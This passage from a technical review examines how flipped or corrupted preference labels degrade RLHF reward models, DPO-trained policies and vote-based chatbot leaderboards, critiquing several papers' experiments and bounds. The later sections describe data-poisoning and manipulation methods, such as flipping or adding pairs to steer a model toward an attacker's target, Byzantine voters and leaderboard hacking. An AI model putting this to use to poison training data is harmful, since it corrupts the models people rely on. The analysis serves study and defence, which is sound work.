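Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
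| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worse, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute partly to the datasets' focus on safety. But four datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish much. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The experiment did not vary the flip rate, so it doesn't show how much more damage flips do where connectivity is low.

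### What shrinkage does to the language model

The optimal policy under a Kullback-Leibler penalty with coefficient β depends on the rewards only through r/β, so flips that multiply every reward by 0.6 have the same effect as dividing β by 0.6. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor therefore acts like a stronger penalty and keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, so its average true reward is 2. The table shows the average true reward of the optimal policy after training on each fitted reward.

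| Flipped labels | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 4.00 |
| 10%, uniform | 3.32 | 4.00 |
| One third, uniform | 2.52 | 3.96 |
| One third, all on A against C | 1.82 | 0.59 |

With uniform flips, the policy still improves, but by less than it should. Nishimori and colleagues prove that this improvement holds in general, because any reward that orders the answers correctly gives an optimal policy better than the reference. A developer who notices the weak improvement can lower β and recover nearly all of the loss. After the targeted flips, lowering β makes the policy much worse, because it then chooses C about three quarters of the time. The table also applies to direct preference optimization, where the fitted gaps directly determine the policy's probabilities.

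Lowering β can correct the scale exactly only if all gaps have shrunk by the same factor, as they do in this symmetrical example. The cap usually compresses large gaps more than small ones. With 10% of labels flipped and each pair fitted alone, a true gap of 6 is fitted as 2.18 and a true gap of 1 as 0.78. Lowering β enough to restore the large gap would make the small one act like a gap of 2.1, so the policy would overreact to minor differences.

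Shrinkage can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives similar rewards to the answers a policy is likely to produce, the policy improves slowly even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The paper's lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3. Flipping a third of labels uniformly cuts the rewards in the three-answer example to a fifth of their size and the variance to 4% of its original value, which multiplies that bound by about 2.9, other things being equal.

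Developers commonly normalise rewards before reinforcement learning, and Razin and colleagues do so in their experiments. Normalising cancels a change of scale, so it would completely undo the effect of the uniform flips in the three-answer example. It would also stretch the reversed step from −0.14 to −2. At β = 1, the policy's average true reward would then fall from 1.82 to 0.30.

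## Experiments with randomly and selectively flipped labels

The three-answer example assumed unlimited data, but developers usually have one label per pair and train a large network on each pair only a few times. To find out how flipped labels affect training in practice, researchers reverse the labels on some of the pairs in an existing dataset, train a model on the altered data, and compare it with one trained on the original labels.

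### Early results

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested the effect of flipped labels on four public datasets, using four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. It concluded that reward models were hardly affected until the flip rate reached 30% to 40%. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

These percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. Thirteen of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. The worst, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, kept 79%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. A model that kept 79% would be right on 55% of pairs and would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

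Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the flip rate rose. Uniform flips should have this effect, since at a flip rate of 30% no answer can win more than 70% of its recorded comparisons. On UltraFeedback, the 30% flip rate cut the calibration error (the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual shares) from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident and the flips made its predictions less extreme. The lower error isn't evidence of a better reward model, because predicting 50% for every pair would give a calibration error of zero.

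Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of flipped labels on the language model instead. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to write summaries and dialogue. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to supply the correct labels and later to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from. Below a flip rate of 30%, each further 10 percentage points of flips lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Later papers often quote only the steeper figure, which is also the one in the abstract. At a flip rate of 45%, the trained model still won more than half the time.

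A win rate would fall slowly at first and then faster even if the underlying quality fell steadily. Suppose the trained model's advantage averages 3 standard deviations without flips and shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. The win rate is then 99.9% with no flips, 88% at a flip rate of 30%, 73% at 40% and 50% at 50%. Raising the flip rate from 0% to 30% lowers the win rate by 11 points, while raising it from 40% to 50% lowers it by 23, because differences in quality barely change a win rate that is close to 100%.

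### Why accuracy hides the damage

Wu measured the size of the reward gaps as well as accuracy, using 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF. The experiment compared DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) with Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Wu trained each model for one pass over the training data, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random, and did not flip any test labels. Every DeBERTa run was repeated with five random seeds and every Gemma run with three.

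The average reward gap on the test pairs fell by half at an estimated flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10% and by 4.5 points at 30%. At 50%, it fell by 17.4 points to chance level, which implies that the model trained on the original labels had an accuracy of about 67%.

Accuracy depends only on whether the reward gap has the right sign, so it doesn't change when a gap shrinks from 2 to 0.2. The share of confident, correct predictions fell from 39% with no flipped labels to almost nothing with 50% of labels flipped, while the share of confident, wrong predictions was low and didn't rise.

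Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. At a flip rate of 30%, DeBERTa ordered 20.4% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. Since accuracy fell by 4.5 points, about 12% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right.

| Flip rate | Accuracy lost | Pairs in a different order | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% | 6% | 5% |
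| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% | 31% | 13% |

Some of this reordering would occur between any two training runs. "Right" and "wrong" here refer to the test labels, which also contain errors. If a quarter of them are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, a model with a true accuracy of *a* has a measured accuracy of 0.25 + 0.5*a*. A measured fall from 67.4% to 62.9% then corresponds to a true fall twice as large, from 85% to 76%.

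Existing errors in the training labels also make the flip rates harder to interpret. Some flips correct labels that were already wrong, so the flips do not simply add to the existing noise, although Wu describes them as additive. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels makes 40% of them wrong, not 55%.

If a network could match every recorded share of wins, uniform flips would halve small gaps at a flip rate of 25% and large gaps at a lower rate. DeBERTa's halving point of 16% is consistent with this, but Gemma's 33% is too high. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, which is plausible, but the two networks also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate. Wu also trained no models at flip rates between 30% and 50%, so Gemma's figure depends on the curve fitted through the other points.

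### Length and best-of-N selection

The ordinary correlation between answer length and reward also rose, from 0.16 for the clean model to 0.22 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.29 at 30%, but it was only 0.15 at 50%. Wu's headline figure of 0.39 at 50% is a rank correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

Shrinking every reward by the same factor would leave these correlations unchanged, so shrinkage alone can't explain them. Random flips may obscure qualities that matter in only a few pairs, but not length, which differs in nearly every pair. Wu did not test this explanation, and it can't account for the result at 50%, where the labels contain no information about length or anything else. Any preference for longer answers there must come from the pretrained network or the training process.

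To test whether these changes affect which answers are chosen, Wu used best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model trained on flipped labels selected its highest-scoring answer from the first N, and the clean reward model scored that answer. The improvement over a random answer shrank as the flip rate rose, from 0.335 reward points with no flips to effectively zero at 50%.

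All the reward models, including the one trained at a flip rate of 50%, gave their chosen answers higher scores as N increased. This would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will therefore see apparent progress whether or not the answers improve.

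The improvement from best-of-N selection vanished only at a 50% flip rate, where accuracy had also fallen to chance and any developer would notice. Wu therefore overstates this case in saying that selection suffers at flip rates that accuracy cannot detect. Intermediate flip rates are more worrying, because selection gets worse while accuracy falls by only a few points. Smaller reward gaps alone can't cause this, since best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards. The flips must also have changed the order, which happens when the reward differences between good and bad answers shrink but the random errors in the fitted rewards do not.

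The clean reward model is a weak measure of how serious the loss is. It was trained on the same HH-RLHF labels, including the quarter or so that may be wrong, and it tends to score longer answers higher. If a model trained on flipped labels chose a better answer than the clean model would have chosen, the clean model's scores would still record a loss. When the same model both picks the answers and scores them, no other way of picking can get a higher score, so the figure of 0.335 may exaggerate what selection achieved. Wu's results therefore measure how far selection drifts from the clean model's choices, which is related to quality but distinct from it. Gao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the scoring model to generate the correct labels, which made its scores right by definition within the experiment.

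The damage is easier to detect with a clean model for comparison, though a developer who had one wouldn't need the corrupted model. Wu used McNemar's test, which checks whether two models make significantly different numbers of mistakes on the same pairs. The test detected the damage in 64% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were flipped, and in all of them when 20% were flipped.

### A puzzle about close pairs

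Wu also tested targeted flips, reversing the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the small-gap pairs nearly eliminated the average reward gap in both networks, while flipping the large-gap pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the small-gap flips, but only 23% after the large-gap flips.

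Under the logistic loss, one would expect the opposite, that flipped labels do more damage on obvious pairs than on close ones. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature whose true weight is 1, and the answers differ on that feature by 0.3 units in 30% of pairs, 1 unit in 40% and 3 units in 30%. Reversing every label on the closest pairs lowers the fitted weight to 0.94. Reversing every label on the most obvious pairs lowers it to −0.44, so the reward model prefers the worse answer in every pair.

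Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. This is true of correct labels, whose influence on training shrinks as the reward gap grows. But an obvious pair with a flipped label has nearly the maximum influence, even though it would have contributed little with the correct label.

Gao and colleagues tested uniform flips, errors drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and errors caused by adding random noise to the true rewards. The last two kinds fall mostly on close pairs, yet they did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same overall rate. This doesn't support the idea that errors on close pairs are especially harmful, but the evidence is indirect because at most about half the labels on their close pairs were reversed, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group.

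The networks might instead have used different features to rank obvious pairs and close pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model trained only on the most obvious pairs quickly learned superficial patterns, such as refusals. Flipping those pairs might then disrupt the superficial patterns without affecting subtler features. But in that case the model should reverse its ranking of the obvious pairs in the test set. If those also make up about 30% of the test set, a change on only 23% of all pairs is too small to fit this explanation well.

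Wu's result may also depend on how the gaps were measured, but the appendix doesn't say which model supplied them or whether a gap counted as negative when that model disagreed with the label. If it did, the result would be harder to explain, because the "smallest" gaps would belong to pairs with suspicious labels, and flipping those should help. Wang and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by training ten reward models and averaging their gaps for each training pair. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs. On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 with the highest average gap and on only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. A reward model trained only on the lowest fifth of the training pairs did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved it.

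A sorting mistake could also explain it. If the code sorted the pairs in reverse, the condition described as flipping close pairs would have flipped obvious ones, and the results would match the theory. Flipping the closest 30% would change the order of many pairs but barely affect the average gap, which is what Wu reports for the other condition. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, and Wu tests none of these explanations. The code is available on request, and DeBERTa is small enough that repeating the experiment with clearly defined gaps would take little compute.

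The answer matters because annotators presumably make most of their errors on close pairs. If Wu's result is right, these errors are far more damaging than the same number of random flips, but if the two conditions were swapped, they are among the least damaging.

### Why moderate flip rates do so little harm

A network that has seen each label only once or twice has had little chance to learn individual errors. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse this early stage of training, when the loss is still close to its starting value. In their model, examples fall into two groups that call for opposite answers, and the network's internal representations of each group cluster around a different direction. Training starts by moving the weights along the line between the two clusters. Flipping labels uniformly at rate ε multiplies the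 length of this movement by 1 − 2ε but doesn't change its direction on average. The direction changes only if the flips are unbalanced by chance, and such imbalances shrink relative to the dataset as it grows.

The error rate on new examples then has the upper bound

c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant, d is the number of dimensions in the representation and γ measures how tightly the clusters are concentrated. The flip rate ε isn't in this formula. It appears only in a condition for the bound to hold, which is that ε must be below one half by a margin of the order of

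((2 + γ) / γ) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of examples. With 512 dimensions and γ = 0.5, the exponential is about 0.00004, so the error is close to zero at any flip rate that satisfies the condition. With γ = 0.125 it is 0.47, and the bound is useless.

Learning from less concentrated data requires many more examples. Im and Li show that N must grow at least as fast as 1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. By this formula, a flip rate of 30% requires about 6 times as many examples as clean data, 40% requires 25 times as many, and 45% requires 100 times as many. This helps explain why the decline in the experiments is gentle at first and steep as the flip rate approaches one half.

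Im and Li tested the theory on statements that a model learns to endorse or reject. In Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of statements to endorse and statements to reject were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 units apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the topic with the wider separation. Accuracy also fell less in an instruction-tuned version of the model, which had wider separations on both topics, and more in a smaller model, which had narrower ones. These results support the theory, but choosing between two fixed responses is much simpler than comparing two long answers.

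Im and Li compared DPO, which uses a logistic loss, with two methods that use a squared loss and a hinge loss. They found similar trends for all three, which suggests that the trends are not specific to the logistic loss. The theory covers all three methods because early training depends mainly on how each loss behaves near a gap of 0. The way the logistic loss treats very implausible labels matters only once the gaps have grown.

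In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of adding more data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the true rewards, and smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. In one set of runs, the labels were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them favoured the answer with the lower true reward. Each pair was labelled once, and training made a single pass over the data.

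With or without this noise, the best improvement from selecting answers grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95% with noisy ones, although log M fitted the noisy results equally well. These percentages measure only how well the formula fits the shape of the curve, so they would be just as high if the noise had halved every improvement.

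Aouad and colleagues also prove that noisy labels can give the same growth rate, at a lower level that depends on the amount of noise. But their noise is the uncertainty that the Bradley-Terry model already assumes, so the results don't show that more data would overcome a third of labels being flipped regardless of the gap.

### When labels also record the strength of a preference

In some datasets, annotators rate how much better one answer is than the other. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on labels from −3 to +3, using a loss that learns how large a reward gap each level represents. Corrupting the labels by shifting them one level had almost no effect. Even with every label shifted, the average score on RewardBench was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean data. Replacing 25% of labels with random ones lowered the score to 0.804,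 replacing 50% lowered it to 0.757, and replacing 75% lowered it to 0.722.

These percentages measure how many labels were changed, and only some changes reverse a preference. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. A random label from −3 to +3 favours the wrong answer only three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of them. When noise is measured by the share of reversed preferences, the results resemble those for ordinary comparisons. They also vary from run to run, since shifting 75% of labels gave a lower score (0.808) than shifting all of them. Afsharrad and colleagues did not repeat the noise tests with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they can't show that recording the strength of preferences makes a reward model more robust.

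### Memorised errors and unbounded gaps

Flips shrink the reward gaps only if the network treats flipped and correct pairs alike, so that fitting one kind worsens the fit to the other. But when each pair has only one label, no label directly contradicts another, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit them all. It can use an incidental detail, such as an unusual phrase, to identify each flipped pair and give it a gap in the wrong direction, without having to shrink the gaps for correct pairs.

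Once every training pair has a positive gap, the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling all the rewards doubles every gap and lowers every loss. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Afsharrad and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own losses and add a penalty to prevent it. Several labels for the same pair would also help if they disagreed. If three of four annotators prefer the same answer, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, however flexible the network is.

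A large model can fit every label without difficulty. The final layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features. If the feature differences of 4,096 comparisons are linearly independent, that layer alone can fit any set of labels on them, including random ones. Training the whole network allows the model to fit many more comparisons, and some preference datasets have fewer than 10,000 pairs.

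The number of passes over the data determines how much of this capacity the network uses. In a single pass, the network trains on each flipped label once, while thousands of correct labels on similar pairs push its scores in the opposite direction. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that networks often don't learn the errors. Their ten reward models were all trained on the pairs with negative average gaps, yet still tended to score the rejected answer higher. Repeated passes give the network more chances to learn those labels individually. Related comparisons can have the same effect within one pass, as Ouyang and colleagues found when they shuffled the comparisons from each ranking.

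Standard ways of discouraging memorisation don't necessarily help. Gao and colleagues found that stronger dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, significantly reduced performance. Increasing the Kullback-Leibler penalty didn't reliably help and sometimes made results worse.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained a plain Bradley-Terry model for eight passes over HelpSteer2, and it misordered 433 pairs on RewardBench. In those pairs, it scored the worse answer higher by 3.8 points on average and by up to 20. Their own method made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 and none above 2.5. These gaps may be smaller partly because the rewards are on a smaller scale, since the penalty on the method's thresholds also discourages large gaps. The experiment didn't vary the flip rate or the number of passes, so we can't tell how many of the large errors come from memorised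 labels. Still, a wrong gap of 20 is hard to reconcile with the shrinkage seen after a single pass.

Held-out loss reveals this overconfidence better than accuracy. Ranking a pair the wrong way by a reward gap of 20 adds 20 to the total loss, but it counts as only one error in the accuracy, the same as a gap of 0.1 in the wrong direction. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the most obvious tenth of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, the training loss quickly fell towards zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose.

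## How much a small dishonest minority can change

Experiments with random flips are a poor guide to the worst case, because random flips partly cancel out, while chosen ones can all push the same way. The worst case is easiest to study on leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes. Each chatbot gets a single Bradley-Terry score, and the logistic loss then has only one minimum. Researchers can therefore change a few votes, refit the scores and be sure that any difference comes from those votes and not from randomness in training.

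### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues found the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena by searching for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes a leaderboard. Testing every pair would have meant refitting the model about 1.65 billion times, so they sorted the votes by their estimated influence on the gap between the top two chatbots. If the effect of removing several votes is the sum of their individual effects, the most damaging set of a given size is the votes at the top of the list. On about 50,000 votes, the check took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

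Refitting the scores without the selected votes confirmed every reported change. The removals in the table are therefore enough to change first place, but fewer might also do it. The search can miss smaller sets because two votes that have little effect separately may have a large effect together.

| Data | Votes or games | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
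| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by a language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions on which annotators, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots. Huang and colleagues suggest that it is sturdier because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But it was also fairly sturdy with a language model as the judge, so the annotators can't be the whole explanation. Measuring votes as a percentage of the total also makes a leaderboard with few chatbots look sturdier. Each of six chatbots takes part in a third of the votes on average, compared with at most 4.4% when there are 45 or more, as on Chatbot Arena. Moving one chatbot's score by a given amount therefore takes at least seven times as large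 a share of all votes on MT-bench as on Chatbot Arena.

That still leaves most of the difference from Chatbot Arena unexplained, and near-ties probably account for much of it. Suppose a chatbot has 4,000 votes with an average curvature of 0.2. Removing one loss in a game it had a 90% chance of winning under the model raises its score by about 0.9 / (4,000 × 0.2), or 0.0011. Two such removals can overturn a lead of at most about 0.002, at which the leader would beat its rival 50.06% of the time. Changing the leader required 38 removals after Huang and colleagues took out all the runner-up's games, and 63 after they took out the games of the second- to fifth-ranked chatbots.

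Swapping the ranks of two nearly equal chatbots does little harm. The same is true of two responses scored by a reward model, because a gap of 0.002 barely affects the policy, whichever response scores higher. The two-vote result is better evidence that the votes can't separate the top two chatbots than that a manipulator could make a bad chatbot win.

Confidence intervals don't rule out this kind of sensitivity. Chatbot Arena also has a ranking in which chatbots with overlapping intervals can share a place, and removing 29 votes changed which chatbot came first there. The intervals reflect random variation in the votes, which is much less damaging. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On each of the other eight datasets they tested, the leader stayed the same in every trial.

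Real attackers are more likely to add or flip votes than to remove them. Adding a vote moves the scores about as far as removing an identical one, in the opposite direction. Flipping an unsurprising vote moves them far more than removing it, because the flip creates an upset, a vote for the lower-scored option. An attacker who can only remove votes depends on upsets already in the data, so if there are few, an attack may take far fewer flips than removals.

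### Climbing a leaderboard

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated deliberate manipulation of a dataset of more than 100,000 public votes on 55 chatbots. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes, about 10% of the total, raised some chatbots by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. The best predictor of how far a chatbot could climb was the number of rivals scoring slightly above it.

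The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. On a leaderboard with 5 million votes, 2% would be 100,000 votes, a serious obstacle. Fleisig and colleagues did not test a live leaderboard, and their main results assume that voters can tell which chatbots wrote the anonymous answers.

Two of the manipulations need no false votes. In one, people ask questions that suit a particular chatbot and then vote honestly. This changes the distribution of comparisons, and it raised chatbots by up to 15 places. One chatbot rose from 33rd to 18th when all the added votes came from prompts in Hungarian.

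The other manipulation is to enter copies of a different chatbot that the favoured one beats more often than its rivals do. Suppose A is the favoured chatbot, but people prefer B to A 52% of the time. A beats C 80% of the time and D 60%, while B beats C 60% of the time and D 90%. If every pair is equally common, B's average win rate is 67.3% and A's is 62.7%, so the fit ranks B above A. Adding a copy of C raises A's average to 67.0% and lowers B's to 65.5%, which puts A ahead.

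If the votes matched a Bradley-Terry model exactly, such copies would make no difference, because the same scores would fit both the old and new comparisons. Their effect comes from chance and from preferences that no single set of scores can represent. In the simulation, each copy was given the original's recorded results, including lucky wins. A real copy would receive new votes, so its effect might be smaller.

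Ten copies raised one chatbot by 15 places, though gains of one to seven places were more typical. Combining copies with favourable prompts raised one chatbot by 45 places, but only nine chatbots gained more than ten places. Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving less weight to wins by weak chatbots. This reduced the largest gain from copies to 8 places, down from 15, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

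### Voters who lie

Theoretical work on dishonest voters usually fixes their share of the population and then works out how well any method can do. The answer depends heavily on how they lie. In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) assume that a share η of voters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the rest follow the same model with the preferences reversed. The effect is the same as that of uniform flips at a rate of 1 − η. Anyone who knows η can work back to the honest shares, so the dishonest voters cause no lasting error and only increase the number of votes required. To identify the best K of n items reliably, one needs on the order of

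n log n / ((2η − 1)² × Δ²)

votes, where Δ is the difference in strength between the K-th item and the next, divided by the greatest strength. Suh and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Compared with a fully honest population, 75% honest voters means 4 times as many votes, and 60% means 25 times as many.

If η is unknown, Suh and colleagues' method estimates it first, and the powers of 2η − 1 and Δ in the bound rise from two to four. The multipliers for dishonesty become 16 and 625. They leave open whether a better method could avoid this increase.

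Dishonest voters do much more damage if they always vote for the worse item than if they vote with the same uncertainty as honest voters. Suppose a share f of voters always vote for the worse item, and the honest voters choose the better item with probability p. The better item gets a share (1 − f)p of the votes. This share falls to one half when f = 1 − 1/(2p).

| Reward gap | Honest votes for the better item | Dishonest voters needed for an even split |
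|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 32% |
| 2 | 88% | 43% |
| 4 | 98% | 49% |

Honest voters split almost evenly on close pairs, so a minority that votes together can change which response wins. If votes are instead flipped at the same rate on every pair, no majority is reversed until that rate reaches 50%.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies "Byzantine" voters, a computing term for participants who may behave in any way. These dishonest voters can coordinate, and they know the true strengths, the honest votes and the ranking method. The paper analyses Rank-Centrality, a popular alternative to maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model. In this method, a walker moves at random from each item to items that have beaten it, and an item's score is the share of time the walker spends there. If all voters are honest, the error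 in these scores approaches zero as the data grow. But if a fixed share of voters, however small, always choose the worse item, there are true strengths for which the error does not approach zero.

The theorem proves that some error remains, but the amount it guarantees is tiny. If the strongest item is three times as strong as the weakest and 10% of voters are dishonest, the lower bound on the relative error is about 0.02%.

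The simulations show much more damage. With 200 items and 30% of voters always choosing the worse item in a pair, the ranking was close to random. The formula above explains why. The simulated strengths were spread evenly between 1 and 100, so honest voters would choose the better item about 69% of the time on average. At that rate, 28% dishonest voters are enough to split the votes evenly. They flip only about 19% of all labels, because an honest voter would sometimes have chosen the worse item anyway.

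Datar and colleagues repair the method by having each voter compare one item with many others. They then look for voters whose combined answers are far from the median, and remove those voters if there are more of them than chance would explain. In simulations where dishonest voters used the strategy most harmful to the repaired method, the repair roughly halved the error.

The guarantee requires far more labels than preference datasets contain. With 1,000 items and 25% dishonest voters, the theorem for the faster version requires about 1,000 votes on every compared pair. By the paper's calculation, the proof's thresholds remove voters only when there are more than about 10²¹ items, so the experiments use looser thresholds. The method also requires knowing which votes came from the same person.

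No correction method can work for every possible set of strengths once half the voters are dishonest. Suppose half the voters follow one set of strengths and half follow another. The votes are the same whichever half is honest, so a method that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other. To tell which half is honest, the developer needs outside information, such as votes from a few annotators they already trust.

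### Steering a trained model

Someone attacking a reward model or a DPO policy usually has a specific target, such as a reward that favours a certain product. The number of corrupted comparisons the attacker needs depends on how strongly the honest ones conflict with that target. Suppose 10,000 pairs differ by one unit of some feature, and the answer with more of it wins 73% of the time, so the feature's fitted weight is 1. To reach a target weight w below 1, the attacker must lower the recorded win rate to σ(w).

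| Target weight | Labels to flip | Pairs to add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 201 | 283 |
| 0 | 2,311 | 4,621 |
| −1 | 4,621 | 17,183 |

All these numbers double if the honest dataset doubles. Preferences about rare features take far fewer corrupted comparisons to erase. If the answers differ on the feature in only 20 of the 10,000 pairs, and those split 15 to 5, five flipped labels or ten added pairs erase the preference.

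Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derive general bounds for an attacker who adds pairs to an honest dataset. The attacker knows everything about the training process and can produce a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. When the policy answers a single prompt and training includes a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the number of added pairs needed is at most about

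(λL² + 2nL) / 0.278

where n is the number of honest pairs, L is the length of the target weight vector and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The 0.278 is the largest value of x / (1 + exp(x)), which limits how much one added pair can contribute. For n = 10,000, L = 1 and a small λ, the bound is about 72,000 pairs.

This bound grows with the dataset, but it gives a number of pairs that is always enough for the attacker. It does not show that a smaller number would fail. The only lower bound in the paper is for DPO, and it is roughly

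λD² / 0.278 − n

where D is the distance between the target policy's weights and the reference policy's. Because n is subtracted, the bound becomes useless for large datasets. With λ = 1 and D = 10, it falls below zero once there are more than 359 honest pairs. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an attacker's target is usually far from the reference policy. With 10,000 honest pairs and λ = 1, D would have to exceed 53. Their conclusion that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF depends on the same bound.

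Yang and colleagues, in their paper on defending DPO, describe this work as proof that misleading a learner may require a large poisoned dataset. However, the theorems don't rule out that a few well-chosen pairs are enough against a large dataset.

For flipped labels there is a lower bound that does not weaken as the dataset grows. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, a 2025 paper with that title, formulates the attacker's problem as reaching a target policy with the fewest flips. In their own attack paper, Yang and colleagues prove a minimum for DPO with a log-linear policy. Each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and at the target policy the flips together must cancel the gradient g of the honest data, so their number must be at least

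‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. This gradient is zero at the honest fit and grows as the target moves away from it. In the one-feature example with β = 1, the bound for a target weight of 0 is about 1,156 flips. That is half the true number, because the bound allows for feature differences twice as long as those in the example. Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee success, since the available pairs may not shift the gradient in the right direction.

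In an experiment on language models, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added corrupted pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the original data. The reward model then preferred the attacker's desired answers 80% to 95% of the time.

### The error that no method can remove

More data can overcome random flips if the developer knows how often they occur. For this case, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) improves this bound to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 4 times as much data instead of 16.

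Corruption chosen by an attacker leaves an error that more data can't remove. Suppose 70% of a million labels favour A over B, and an attacker may have changed up to 5% of all labels. Before the attack, the share favouring A could have been anywhere from 65% to 75%, which puts the reward gap between 0.62 and 1.10. The labels are consistent with every value in that range, so no method can determine which is right. For small amounts of corruption, the width of the range is proportional to the share of labels the attacker can change. The range is much wider when nearly all labels favour the same answer. If 97% favour A, the original share could have been anywhere from 92% to 100%, and the gap anywhere from 2.4 to infinity.

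Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, show how close a method can come to this limit when an attacker may change a share ε of the comparisons in any way. They study several agents learning together. If the honest data cover every direction in feature space well, the final error is nearly proportional to ε, plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. This dependence on ε matches earlier results for a single agent, where it is known to be the best possible. The method relies on trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the comparisons that fit worst.

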